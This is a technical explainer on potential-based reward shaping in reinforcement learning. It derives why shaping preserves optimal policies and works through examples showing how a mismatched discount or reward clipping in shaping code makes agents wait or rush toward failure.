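# Discount and Reward-Processing Errors That Break Potential-Based Reward Shaping

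## How potential-based shaping works and what its guarantee assumes

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Potential-based reward shaping gives the agent extra reward as it makes progress, in a form that does not change which behaviour is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved this guarantee in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The proof applies to a precise formula under precise conditions, and small programming choices can alter the formula or violate the conditions.

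### The decision problem

Researchers usually model the agent's task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s, a distribution over starting states, a reward R(s, a, s′) for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state's probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

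A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. When an agent follows a policy it traces out a path of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and the return of that path is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + γ³R₃ + …

Here Rₜ is the reward on step t. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away is discounted to about 37% of its original value.

The value function V(s) of a policy is the agent's expected return from state s if it follows that policy. The Q-function, Q(s, a), is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return, and the policy ordering is the ranking of all policies by expected return.

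### Why designers add rewards

In many tasks the reward R comes late or rarely. An agent that starts out acting at random may take a very long time to reach the goal, and until it does it has nothing to learn from. So designers add a shaping term F to the reward. The agent trains on R + F, but the designer still judges it on R alone.

Shaping rewards can teach an agent the wrong behaviour. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because it earned reward while heading towards the goal and received no penalty for the rest of each circle.

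*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, uses a short row of positions, with the goal at one end, to illustrate the problem. Each move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. If moves towards the goal earn a bonus of 3, a step forward gives +2 and a step back still gives −1. Stepping forward and back therefore earns +1, so the agent does better to shuttle back and forth forever than to finish. The fix is to subtract the bonus when the agent steps back. Each position gets a number that rises by 3 per step towards the goal, and the agent receives the change in that number as extra reward. A step forward still gives +2, but a step back now gives −4, so the round trip gives −2, as it did before shaping.

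### The shaping term and why it cancels

The number attached to each state is its potential, Φ(s). It is meant to say how promising the state is; a common choice is minus the distance to the goal. With discounting, the shaping term for a step from s to s′ is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the same discount factor that appears in the return.

Take any path of n steps, from s₀ to sₙ. Its shaping terms contribute to the return the discounted sum

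Σ γᵗ [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)], for t from 0 to n − 1.

Multiplying out the bracket splits this into what the agent receives for arriving in states and what it pays for leaving them:

Σ γᵗ⁺¹Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Σ γᵗΦ(sₜ).

Written term by term, that is

[γΦ(s₁) + γ²Φ(s₂) + … + γⁿΦ(sₙ)] − [Φ(s₀) + γΦ(s₁) + … + γⁿ⁻¹Φ(sₙ₋₁)].

Every term from γΦ(s₁) to γⁿ⁻¹Φ(sₙ₋₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus. What survives is

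γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

This cancellation is called telescoping. In a task that never ends, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero as n grows, provided γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. In a task that ends, the designer has to set the potential of the terminal state to zero, because otherwise this term depends on where and when the agent finishes. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which potentials of 1000 and 10 on two terminal states make the agent prefer an ending worth 0 to one worth 100.

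Either way, the total is −Φ(s₀) and doesn't depend on the agent's route. For example, let γ = 0.9 and let the agent pass through states with potentials 2, 5 and 4 before it terminates. The three shaping terms are 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5, then 0.9 × 4 − 5 = −1.4, then 0 − 4 = −4. Their discounted sum is 2.5 − 1.26 − 3.24 = −2. An agent that terminates directly from the first state also gets 0 − 2 = −2.

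Individual steps, including several in a loop, can therefore carry a positive shaping reward. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, corrects the common misstatement that a loop must produce zero shaping reward. A loop of k steps from s back to s produces (γᵏ − 1)Φ(s), which is negative when Φ(s) is positive. But because the agent returns to s k steps later, the shaping still to come shrinks from −Φ(s) to −γᵏΦ(s). The shaping from the loop and the shaping still to come add up to −Φ(s), the same total as without the loop, so the agent gains nothing from the shaping by looping.

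### What shifts and what stays

Since the shaping total is −Φ(s₀) on every path from s₀, it is −Φ(s₀) on average under every policy. If the starting state is random, the shift is the average of −Φ over starting states, which the policy cannot influence either. The same argument applies from any state onwards, so for every policy

V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s) and Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s),

where the primes mark the shaped task. Within a state, shaping lowers the Q-value of every action by the same amount, so the gaps between actions stay as they were. Near-optimal policies keep their standing too. If a policy falls 2 points short of the best in the shaped task, it falls 2 points short in the original, a useful property given that practical training rarely reaches the exact optimum.

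Although shaping leaves the ranking unchanged, it helps by giving the agent information earlier. If the designer knew the optimal value function and used it as the potential, the expected shaped reward for an action would be Q(s, a) − V(s) under the optimal policy. This is zero for the best action and negative for any other, so the agent could act perfectly by looking one step ahead. A rough estimate of the optimal value function gives part of that benefit. As Klassen recounts, Ng and colleagues tested the idea on a grid where each attempted move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise went in a random direction. Their potential was minus the grid distance to the goal, divided by 0.8, and they also tried half that value.

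The mechanism is even easier to understand in tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of Q-values and updates it after each step. Bahrpeyma describes a 2003 result by Wiewiora showing that a learner that starts its table at zero and receives the shaping term makes the same updates as an unshaped learner that starts its table at Φ(s). The two behave identically as long as their rule for picking actions depends only on differences between Q-values.

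Potential-based shaping is not guaranteed to speed up learning. A bad potential leaves the best policy unchanged but can still lead the agent to explore in the wrong direction. Neural network learners are also sensitive to details that are irrelevant in theory. Bahrpeyma cites a 2025 finding by Müller and Kudenko that adding a constant to the potential made shaping measurably more effective.

### The 1999 theorem in both directions

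The first half of the theorem follows from the derivation above. If F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for some potential Φ, then the shaped and original tasks have the same optimal policies, for any transition probabilities and any task reward. The course notes *Reward Shaping* credit Porteus with a similar result in 1975, under the name "transformation method".

Ng and colleagues also proved that if F does not have this form, there exist transition probabilities and a task reward for which no optimal policy of the shaped task is optimal in the original. The argument, in outline, uses a result about path totals. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) shows that any bounded reward term with the same discounted total on all infinite paths from a given start must be potential shaping. Any other bounded term therefore has different totals on some two paths from the same state. Suppose the term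 adds 1 more on path A than on path B, and the environment lets the agent choose between them and gives 0.5 more task reward for B. Then B is optimal in the original task, but the shaped agent chooses A because its combined total is 0.5 higher.

The theorem guarantees that such an environment exists, but the designer may be working in a different one. A shaping term that never exceeds ε in size can change a return by at most ε/(1 − γ), so it cannot reverse the ranking of two policies whose expected returns differ by more than 2ε/(1 − γ). A faulty term may therefore do no visible harm in one task but serious harm in another.

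The 1999 proof allows any state to lead to any other. Designers usually know more than that about their environment, for example that a robot can't jump across a maze, so other forms of shaping might be safe for them. Jenner and colleagues proved that, for discounted tasks that never end, the potential-based form remains the only safe one even when the designer knows that many transitions are impossible. Their proof requires that wherever a state has two possible successors, different actions could lead to them. A designer who knows that the maze is a grid but not where the walls are therefore gets no extra freedom. Stronger assumptions do allow some, and Bahrpeyma reviews several constructions that preserve the optimum without taking the classical form.

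### Which changes to a reward keep the ranking

For judging an implementation, a sharper result is available. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked when two reward functions produce the same policy ordering in a given environment with a given γ. For finite sets of states and actions, with every state reachable, they proved that this happens exactly when one reward can be turned into the other by some combination of three changes:

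- Potential shaping, with the γ that defines the return.
- Redistribution of reward among the possible outcomes of an action, so long as the action's expected reward in that state stays the same. If an action leads to two states with equal probability, paying 10 for one and 0 for the other is equivalent to paying 5 for both.
- Multiplication of the whole reward by one positive constant.

Because the result holds in both directions, it can be used as a test. If a change to the reward cannot be built from these three, it reverses the order of some pair of policies, or creates or breaks a tie between them. The optimal policy may still stay the same, since Skalse and Abate also describe a wider class of changes that preserves only the optimum. But checking whether a change belongs to that class requires knowing which actions are already optimal, and a designer who knew that would not need shaping.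 A learner also spends most of its training among suboptimal policies, where the direction of improvement depends on how those policies are ranked.

Adding the same constant c to every reward is harmless in a task that never ends, because it is equivalent to potential-based shaping with Φ = −c/(1 − γ) in every state. In a task that ends, the agent stops collecting c when the episode does, so the total added reward depends on the episode's length, and the ranking of policies can change.

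The numerical size of a change to a reward function is a poor guide to its effect on how policies are ranked. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, point out that two reward functions can be arbitrarily far apart and rank all policies identically, or arbitrarily close and rank them in opposite order. Multiplying a reward by a thousand illustrates the first case, and shrinking a reward and its negative towards zero illustrates the second.

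### The two assumptions

The telescoping proof uses γ in two places, which are usually implemented in separate pieces of code. The designer writes one γ into F, and the learning algorithm uses the other to compute the weights γᵗ. The two must be equal for the potentials to cancel, because the γΦ(s′) added on entering s′ has to offset the Φ(s′) subtracted one step later, when rewards are discounted by another factor of γ. If the designer uses a different shaping discount γ_s, each step leaves a residual reward of (γ_s − γ)Φ(s′), which can give the agent an incentive to wait or to rush. The mistake is easy to make. Ng and colleagues ran their grid experiment with γ = 1, where Φ(s′) − Φ(s) is the correct shaping term, but the same line of code is wrong in a learner that discounts.

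The proof also assumes that the learner receives F as the designer wrote it. Many training programs alter rewards by clipping them to a fixed range or dividing them by a running estimate of their spread. Dividing R + F by a fixed positive number is safe because it scales all rewards equally. Clipping can reduce a large positive shaping reward but leave unchanged the smaller negative ones that should offset it. A divisor that changes during training can give a positive shaping reward and the negative one that should offset it different weights.

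## What a wrong discount rewards: waiting and rushing

The discount in the shaping code, γ_s, can differ from the learner's γ. This usually happens because the programmer left the discount out and wrote Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which makes γ_s equal to 1, or changed the learner's γ without updating the copy in the shaping code. The agent then receives the correct shaping term plus an extra reward on almost every step. A positive extra reward teaches the agent to put off finishing the task, while a negative one teaches it to end the episode as soon as it can, even by failing.

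### The residual reward

To isolate the extra reward, add and subtract γΦ(s′):

γ_sΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ_s − γ)Φ(s′).

The bracketed part is the correct shaping term, which cannot change the ranking of policies. The rest, (γ_s − γ)Φ(s′), is a residual reward that the agent receives each time it arrives in a state s′. If the programmer left the discount out, the residual is (1 − γ)Φ(s′), which is 0.05 per step when γ = 0.99 and the potential is 5.

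*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026), a study of shaping in small grid-navigation tasks, writes the correct shaping term as the sum of progress, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), and a per-step term, (γ − 1)Φ(s′). Code that omits the discount keeps only the progress term.

A programmer could reasonably take the γ in the shaping term for a bug and remove it, because when potentials are positive, it slightly lowers the reward on every step, including steps in the right direction. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) shows that a step earns a positive shaping reward only if it raises the potential by more than Φ(s)(1 − γ)/γ. At γ = 0.99 and a potential of 200, a step that raises the potential by 1 earns 0.99 × 201 − 200 = −1.01.

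The penalty for staying at a positive potential removes the incentive to delay the end of an episode. An agent that climbs from a state with potential 0 to one with potential 5 collects shaping reward on the way up, then loses 5 when the episode ends, because the terminal state has potential zero. Since the learner discounts the future, delaying that loss by one step reduces its weight to 5γ, a gain of 5(1 − γ). The correct shaping term subtracts exactly that amount for each step the agent stays at potential 5, like interest on a loan, so the agent gains nothing by waiting. With a shaping discount of γ_s, the term subtracts 5(1 − γ_s) per step instead. If γ_s is 1, it subtracts nothing, and the agent gains by waiting.

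Over a path of n steps, the faulty shaping terms add up to

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) + (γ_s − γ) Σ γᵗΦ(sₜ₊₁), for t from 0 to n − 1.

The first two pieces are the telescoped total of the correct term, which equals −Φ(s₀) when the episode ends. The last piece does not telescope, and it depends on which states the agent visits, when it visits them and how long it stays. In effect, the designer has added a second task that rewards the agent in proportion to the potential of each state it enters.

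### Bonus or cost

The sign of the residual depends on the sign of γ_s − γ and the sign of Φ.

| Shaping discount | Potential | Residual reward per step | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ_s above γ (for example, γ left out) | positive | bonus | waiting |
| γ_s above γ | negative | cost | rushing |
| γ_s below γ | positive | cost | rushing |
| γ_s below γ | negative | bonus | waiting |

The step into a terminal state carries no residual because the potential there is zero, so the agent receives the bonus or penalty only while the episode is running. It gains from prolonging the episode if the residual is a bonus and from ending it if the residual is a penalty. The residual is the same whether the episode ends in success or failure.

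The same line of code can therefore produce opposite behaviour in two projects. Leaving out γ encourages the agent to dawdle if the potentials are positive, such as a count of completed subgoals, and to give up if they are negative, such as minus the distance to the goal. If a potential is positive in some states and negative in others, the agent lingers in the positive states and hurries through the negative ones.

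The incentive to wait is part of a more general problem with repeated bonuses. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that a bonus on every step can favour longer trajectories or delayed termination in episodic tasks. The reward functions it studies, which language models generated, also did not enforce the discount correction, so the best policy was not guaranteed to stay the same.

In a task that never ends, the agent cannot wait or rush in this sense, and only differences in potential between states matter. The residual draws the agent towards states with high potential if γ_s is above γ, and towards states with low potential, which the designer thought least promising, if γ_s is below γ.

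### Why a γ close to 1 does not help

The usual defence of leaving out γ is that learners use values like 0.99 or 0.999, so the missing factor hardly matters. Each step's residual is indeed small. But a learner with a larger γ also gives more weight to later steps, so it adds up more of these small rewards. If the agent stays forever in a state of potential φ, they come to

(γ_s − γ)φ(1 + γ + γ² + …) = φ(γ_s − γ)/(1 − γ).

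When γ_s = 1, this equals φ for any γ. For example, if φ = 5 and γ = 0.9, the agent gets 0.5 per step and the discount weights sum to 10. If γ = 0.999 instead, it gets 0.005 per step and the weights sum to 1,000. The total is 5 in both cases.

For other shaping discounts it helps to rewrite the fraction (γ_s − γ)/(1 − γ) as

1 − (1 − γ_s)/(1 − γ).

The effect therefore depends on the ratio of 1 − γ_s to 1 − γ, and the difference between the two discounts can mislead. Suppose the shaping code uses γ_s = 0.99. Staying forever is worth +0.8φ to a learner with γ = 0.95, but −9φ to one with γ = 0.999. The second pair of discounts is much closer together, yet the effect is more than ten times as large. At γ = 0.9999 it reaches −99φ. A shaping discount that is too high (but no higher than 1) can never add more than φ, while one that is too low can subtract any multiple of it. Raising the learner's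 γ to make it more far-sighted, without changing the shaping code, risks the more dangerous error of a shaping discount that is too low.

The defence does hold for short episodes. Over n steps, leaving out γ adds at most n(1 − γ) times the largest potential, which is 2% of that potential when γ = 0.999 and n = 20. But something other than the agent has to keep the episodes short, because an incentive to wait gives the agent a reason to prolong them.

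### Waiting beside the goal

An agent is in a state with potential φ, one step from a goal worth R. It can enter the goal or stand still, and there are no other rewards. The shaping code omits γ.

Entering the goal gives a reward of R + 0 − φ, and standing still gives φ − φ = 0 on every step. With R = 1 and φ = 5, the agent gets −4 for finishing and 0 for never finishing, so it never finishes. At γ = 0.99, waiting 100 steps before entering would raise the return from −4 to −1.46, and waiting longer would bring it closer to 0, but it would always stay negative.

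With the correct shaping term, standing still gives a reward of 0.99 × 5 − 5 = −0.05 per step, for a discounted total of −5. The return for finishing is still −4, so the agent finishes. The difference of 1 equals the task reward.

If the shaping code omits γ, the agent waits whenever φ exceeds R, regardless of the learner's discount γ. If the code uses a shaping discount γ_s between γ and 1, the agent waits when φ exceeds R(1 − γ)/(γ_s − γ). With γ_s = 0.99 and γ = 0.95, the threshold is 1.25R. A potential of 5 beside a goal worth 1 is far above that, so the agent still waits.

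In theory, the ideal potential is the optimal value function, which equals R one step from the goal and so falls exactly on this threshold. An agent with that potential and no γ in its shaping code is therefore indifferent between finishing and staying one step away forever. If the designer overestimates the value even slightly, the agent waits.

Müller and Kudenko reach the same upper bound on the potential for a different reason. They assume correct discounting and look at the learner's first updates. If Q-values start at zero and only the goal gives a reward, then entering the goal from s gives a shaped reward of R − Φ(s). The potential has to stay below R, or the agent's first success will lower its value estimate for the action that led to it. In a correctly shaped task this slows learning, but later updates can correct the estimate. When γ is missing, more training does not help, because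 avoiding the goal maximizes the agent's reward.

In a navigation task, turning on the spot or bumping into a wall has the same effect as standing still if the potential depends only on position. An agent that has to keep moving can step back and forth between two states. If the neighbouring state has potential 4, the shaping rewards are −1, +1, −1, +1 and so on, with a discounted total of about −0.5, which is still better than −4. Looping gains the agent nothing under the correct shaping term, but with γ missing it can increase the agent's return by postponing the negative shaping reward that offsets earlier positive ones.

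A small penalty per step may not stop the agent from waiting. Suppose the task subtracts c from the reward on every step, including the step into the goal. Finishing is worth −4 − c, and waiting forever is worth −c/(1 − γ), which is −100c at γ = 0.99. The agent finishes only if c is above about 0.04, so it would still wait with a typical-looking penalty of 0.01.

A time limit changes the behaviour. Suppose the episode ends after 200 steps, the code sets the potential to zero at that point, and the agent can see the clock. The agent's best plan is then to stand beside the goal for 199 steps and enter on the last one, which reduces the −4 to −0.54. This is easy to miss because the agent's success rate would be 100%.

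If the programmer also forgets to set the goal's potential to zero, the threshold for waiting changes. Entering a goal with potential φ_g gives a reward of R + φ_g − φ, so the agent waits only when φ exceeds R + φ_g. With φ_g = 6 in the example, entering gives 1 + 6 − 5 = 2, and the agent enters immediately. Potentials normally rise towards the goal, so code with both mistakes can appear to work in a task where reaching the goal is the only way to end an episode. But shaping is still not guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy, because every terminal state now adds its own potential to its task reward. The agent can come to prefer a failure state with a high potential, much as in Grześ's example with two endings.

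### Rushing into a pit

Now let the potential be minus the number of steps to the goal. The agent starts 20 steps away from a goal worth 1. A pit next to the start ends the episode with a reward of 0. The learner uses γ = 0.99, but the shaping code omits γ. The goal and the pit both have potential zero.

Each step towards the goal earns a shaping reward of 1. Under the correct term it would earn slightly more: the first step would pay 0.99 × (−19) + 20 = 1.19. The missing amounts are the residual rewards, which run −0.19, −0.18, −0.17 and so on, down to zero on the step into the goal. Their discounted sum is −1.79. The goal's reward of 1 arrives on the twentieth step and is worth 0.99¹⁹, or 0.83. Apart from the 20 that every path collects from the correct part of the shaping, the walk is worth

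0.83 − 1.79 = −0.96.

Stepping into the pit has no residual and no task reward, so it is worth 0. The agent prefers the pit.

Adding up the raw rewards gives the same answer. The walk earns 20 rewards of 1, worth 18.21 after discounting, and the goal reward brings the total to 19.04. The pit gives 0 − (−20) = 20 at once. An agent at potential −20 can collect a shaping reward of 20 by ending the episode. The correct shaping term adds reward at each step the agent waits, which offsets the discounting of that 20. Without this addition, the agent does best to end the episode immediately, and the pit is the nearest way to do so.

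The agent still prefers the pit even when the pit is up to five steps away, as long as it can get there while staying 20 steps from the goal.

The total penalty grows roughly with the square of the distance to the goal, because a longer walk has more steps and each step is penalized more when it starts further away. From 14 steps away the agent still narrowly prefers the goal to an adjacent pit, but from 15 it prefers the pit. Raising γ to 0.999 helps here because the walk has a fixed length, but it only moves the boundary from 14 steps to 44.

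Dividing the potential by 20 helps much more. With Φ = −distance/20, the residual for the whole walk shrinks to −0.09, so the walk is worth 0.74 and the agent chooses the goal again. At this distance and discount, it does so as long as the potential changes by less than about 0.46 per step. Under correct shaping, the scale of the potential affects only how fast the agent learns, but here it also determines whether the agent learns to go to the goal.

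A rushing incentive can do damage even where the agent would not jump into a pit. Suppose we return to the original potential and the agent is 10 steps from the goal. Walking there is worth 0.91 in the original task and 0.48 with the residual, so the agent still prefers walking to jumping into an adjacent pit. Suppose it can also leap, landing in the goal half the time and in the pit the other half. In the original task the leap is worth 0.5, far less than the walk. The leap ends the episode in one step, so it is still worth 0.5 with the residual, and the agent now prefers it to walking.

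Positive potentials lead to the same behaviour when the shaping discount is too low. Suppose the shaping discount is 0.99, the learner uses 0.999, and the agent is 50 steps from a goal worth 1, with a potential of about 5 along the whole route. Each arrival before the goal adds a residual of −0.009 × 5 = −0.045. After discounting, the residuals sum to −2.15 and the goal contributes 0.95, so the walk is worth −1.20 and a nearby pit is again the better choice.

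### Adding a constant to the potential

With the correct discount, the designer can add a constant c to the potential of every non-terminal state without changing the best policy. Khabibullaev and Dandekar show that this lowers the reward by c(1 − γ) on each ordinary step and by c on the final step, so the discounted total for any episode that reaches a terminal state falls by exactly c, regardless of the episode's length.

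If the shaping code omits γ, the constant c cancels on every step except the last, where it adds −c to the reward. This changes the discounted return of an n-step episode by −cγⁿ⁻¹, which does depend on n. When c is positive, the agent can reduce this penalty by ending the episode later, whereas a negative c gives a bonus that is largest if the agent ends the episode immediately.

The pit example illustrates the effect. Adding 20 to the potential gives Φ = 20 − distance, which is zero at the start and 19 beside the goal. The table gives the agent's total discounted reward for three courses of action.

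| Course of action | Correct γ, Φ = −distance | Correct γ, Φ = 20 − distance | No γ, Φ = −distance | No γ, Φ = 20 − distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the goal | 20.83 | 0.83 | 19.04 | 2.51 |
| Step into the pit | 20.00 | 0.00 | 20.00 | 0.00 |
| Walk up to the goal and stop beside it | 20.00 | 0.00 | 17.38 | 17.38 |

With the correct γ, reaching the goal is better by 0.83 under either potential. Without γ, the agent jumps into the pit under the first potential and stops just short of the goal under the second, even though both potentials rank the states in the same order, with the same differences between them.

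No constant makes the agent finish in this example. Reaching the goal beats falling into the pit only if the constant is above about 5.5, and it beats waiting beside the goal only if the constant is below 2.

This matters in practice because Müller and Kudenko recommend adding a constant to the potential to speed up learning. The constant is b/(γ − 1), which raises the reward of every non-terminal step by b, and they choose b to suit the learner's initial Q-values. If the code omits γ, the constant cancels out on those steps and changes only the final step's reward, adding b/(1 − γ). For b = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the agent gets an extra reward of 1 for reaching any terminal state, good or bad. Müller and Kudenko warn that even with the correct discount, the constant can give all terminal states a large positive or negative shaping reward and so steer exploration towards or away from them. With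 the correct discount, however, the best policy stays the same.

### When a mismatch is harmless

The residual formula also limits how much harm a mismatch can do. Let M be the highest potential the agent can reach and m the lowest, counting the terminal state's zero if the episode can end. Treat an agent whose episode has ended as one that stays at potential zero forever. The residual rewards on any path then sum to γ_s − γ times a weighted sum of potentials between m and M, and the weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1 − γ). Two policies that start from the same state can therefore differ in expected residual by at most

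D = |γ_s − γ|(M − m)/(1 − γ).

If two policies' expected returns in the original task differ by more than D, the mismatch cannot reverse their order. The best policy for the mismatched agent therefore falls short of the true optimum by at most D. When all potentials have the same sign, this is half the general bound for small shaping errors.

If the code leaves out γ, D is M − m. With a potential that runs from 0 to 0.1, the agent can lose at most 0.1 of return, at any γ below 1. With a potential from 0 to 5, it can lose up to 5. No tighter general bound is possible, because in the waiting example the agent that stands still forever collects exactly 5 more in residual reward than the agent that goes in.

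A hard limit on episode length tightens the bound. If every episode reaches a terminal state within N steps, D is multiplied by 1 − γᴺ⁻¹, which is 0.17 for 20 steps at γ = 0.99. With Φ = −distance/20, which runs from −1 to 0, D is then 0.17. This is well below the 0.83 gap between the goal and the pit, so the bound guarantees that the agent still chooses the goal. With Φ = −distance, D is 3.5, so the bound no longer guarantees this, and the agent did choose the pit. A designer who deliberately picks a different shaping discount can also use D to see how much worse the agent might do.

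The size of the potential does not matter in a few situations. One is when the learner uses γ = 1, because Φ(s′) − Φ(s) is then already correct and a discount in the shaping code would create a mismatch. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) uses this form to train a conversational model whose only original reward comes at the end of each conversation. The shaping rewards each turn by the change in potential. The potential is zero at the start and end, so the changes cancel and the total for each conversation equals the original reward. A constant potential is also safe in a task that never ends, because every policy then collects the same residual.

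Outside such special cases, a mismatch usually changes the order of at least some policies, even if the best policy stays the best. This happens because the residual generally cannot be built from the three reward changes that Skalse and Abate proved preserve the ranking.

### No mismatch is safe for every potential

For a fixed potential, D shrinks to zero as the two discounts approach each other. However, Skalse and Abate proved in their 2024 work on sensitivity to misspecification that no single tolerance, such as agreement to three decimal places, works for all potentials.

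The theorem comes from inverse reinforcement learning, in which an observer tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. The observer has to assume a discount, and Skalse and Abate asked how wrong the inferred reward can be if the agent used a different one. They measured the error on a scale from 0, where the inferred and true rewards rank all policies identically, to 1, where they rank them in opposite order. If the two discounts differ at all, the observer cannot guarantee an error below 0.5, which is about the distance between two unrelated reward functions. The result holds for every inference method whose model of behaviour is unaffected by potential shaping, including the standard ones. It applies in every environment except those where the agent's actions never influence what happens next.

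Skalse and Abate explain the theorem with an example of three states. From s₀ the agent can go directly to s₂, or go to s₁ first and then to s₂. Give s₁ a potential of x and the other two states a potential of zero. Shaping with a discount of γ_s adds γ_s·x to the step from s₀ to s₁ and subtracts x from the step from s₁ to s₂. An agent that discounts by γ_s sees no change in the value of the detour, since γ_s·x − γ_s·x = 0. An agent that discounts by γ sees the detour change by

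γ_s·x − γ·x = (γ_s − γ)x.

This is the residual reward for arriving in s₁. Suppose the direct route is worth 1 more than the detour in the original task, and the discounts are γ_s = 0.99 and γ = 0.98. Any x above 100 makes the detour look better. If the discounts differ by only 0.001, x must be above 1,000. A large enough potential can change the agent's choice, however small the mismatch.

The proof of the theorem relies on the fact that an observer who sees only behaviour cannot distinguish a reward function from the same function plus any multiple of a shaping term. Under a second discount, the shaping term leaves a residual that grows with the multiplier and eventually outweighs the original reward. A large negative multiplier then gives nearly the opposite ranking from a large positive one. Since both reward functions produce the same behaviour under the first discount, any guess the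 observer makes is at least 0.5 away from one of them. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add that such reward functions can also have different optimal policies under the second discount.

Someone who implements shaping is in a better position than the observer because they wrote the potential and can look up its range, while the theorem covers potentials of any size. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the set of possible rewards might avoid the result. In the three-state example, a designer who keeps all potentials between 0 and 10 can tolerate any mismatch smaller than 0.1, because the residual then stays below the difference of 1 between the two routes.

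## Finding the discount the learner actually uses

Small potentials limit the damage from a mismatched discount, but a designer who knows the learner's discount can avoid the mismatch. That discount can differ from the gamma in the configuration file when the training program repeats each action for several simulation steps, uses actions of different lengths, or keeps several value estimates, each with its own discount. In all these cases, the shaping discount for a transition must equal the factor by which the learner multiplies the next state's value when it updates on that transition.

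### The matching rule

Many learners improve their value estimates by comparing two predictions. Before a step the learner has an estimate V(s). After the step it has the reward r and an estimate for the next state. The difference is the temporal-difference error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

A positive error means the step went better than expected. In an actor-critic learner, the critic uses these errors to correct its value estimates, and the actor uses them to make good actions more likely.

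Suppose the critic of a shaped learner has learned V − Φ, which is the value function of the shaped task. Its error is

δ′ = r + [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + γ[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] − [V(s) − Φ(s)] = δ.

The shaping term adds γΦ(s′) to the reward, and the critic's estimate of s′, which is lower by Φ(s′), cancels it after discounting. If the code uses a different shaping discount γ_s, the TD error becomes δ + (γ_s − γ)Φ(s′), where δ is the unshaped error and the second term is the residual reward. For example, let r = 0 and γ = 0.99, with unshaped values V(s) = 0.8 and V(s′) = 0.9 and potentials Φ(s) = 4 and Φ(s′) = 5. The error is 0.091 both without shaping and with correct shaping. If the shaping code omits γ, so that γ_s = 1, the error is 0.141.

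Khabibullaev and Dandekar point out that the identity also requires zero potential in terminal states, correct handling of time limits and an unnormalized reward. They add that the critic may struggle to learn V − Φ if the potential depends on something the agent cannot see, such as its position on a map. Until the critic has learned V − Φ, the shaped and unshaped errors differ, and this difference is how shaping can speed up learning.

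The shaping term must use the same factor g that the learner applies to the next state's value, which makes it gΦ(s′) − Φ(s). The derivation holds even if g is not γ. On a step into a terminal state, g is 0 because no further reward follows, so the term is −Φ(s). The requirement that terminal states have zero potential follows from this rule. At a time limit, the task could have continued, so a learner that handles the limit correctly still adds γV(s′), and the last state keeps its usual potential.

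| Learner's update | Factor on the next state's value | Matching shaping term |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discounted step | γ | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) |
| Step into a terminal state | 0 | −Φ(s) |
| Undiscounted or average-reward step | 1 | Φ(s′) − Φ(s) |
| Four simulation steps that the learner treats as one | γ | γΦ(s₄) − Φ(s₀) |
| Action lasting k steps, discounted by its length | γᵏ | γᵏΦ(sₖ) − Φ(s₀) |

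Some learners sum n discounted rewards and then add a value estimate multiplied by γⁿ. Their shaping code should still use γ at each step, not γⁿ, because the learner discounts each reward separately and the shaping terms then telescope to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). The same holds for generalized advantage estimation, which combines the errors of successive steps.

### Progress coded as a plain difference

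Programmers often leave γ out because they think of the shaping reward as progress, and the natural way to measure progress is to subtract the old value from the new one. LunarLander, a standard benchmark in which an agent lands a small spacecraft, works this way. The source file *lunar_lander.py* computes a potential from the state:

Φ = −100 × distance − 100 × speed − 100 × tilt + 10 for each leg on the ground.

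The reward at each step is then `shaping - self.prev_shaping`, minus 0.30 if the main engine is at full power and minus 0.03 if a side engine fires.

The constants in the file put the lander at a starting height of 1.41, so its potential is about −141, and the random initial push lowers the potential further. For a learner with γ = 0.99, the residual reward is 0.01 × (−141), or about −1.4 per step. Near the starting height, this per-step penalty is almost five times the penalty for firing the main engine and 47 times the penalty for firing a side engine. This gives the learner an incentive to rush, which weakens as the lander descends. Once both legs stand on the pad, the potential is about +20, and the residual becomes a bonus of 0.2 per step for waiting. That is too small to matter, because delaying the final reward of 100 by one step reduces its discounted value by 1.

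The plain difference is nevertheless a reasonable choice for a benchmark. Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander* documentation defines an episode's score as the undiscounted sum of its rewards and counts 200 points as a solution. In an undiscounted sum, plain differences do telescope. The code replaces the last step's reward with +100 for coming to rest or −100 for crashing or leaving the screen, so an episode of n steps scores

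Φ(sₙ₋₁) − Φ(s₀) − fuel ± 100.

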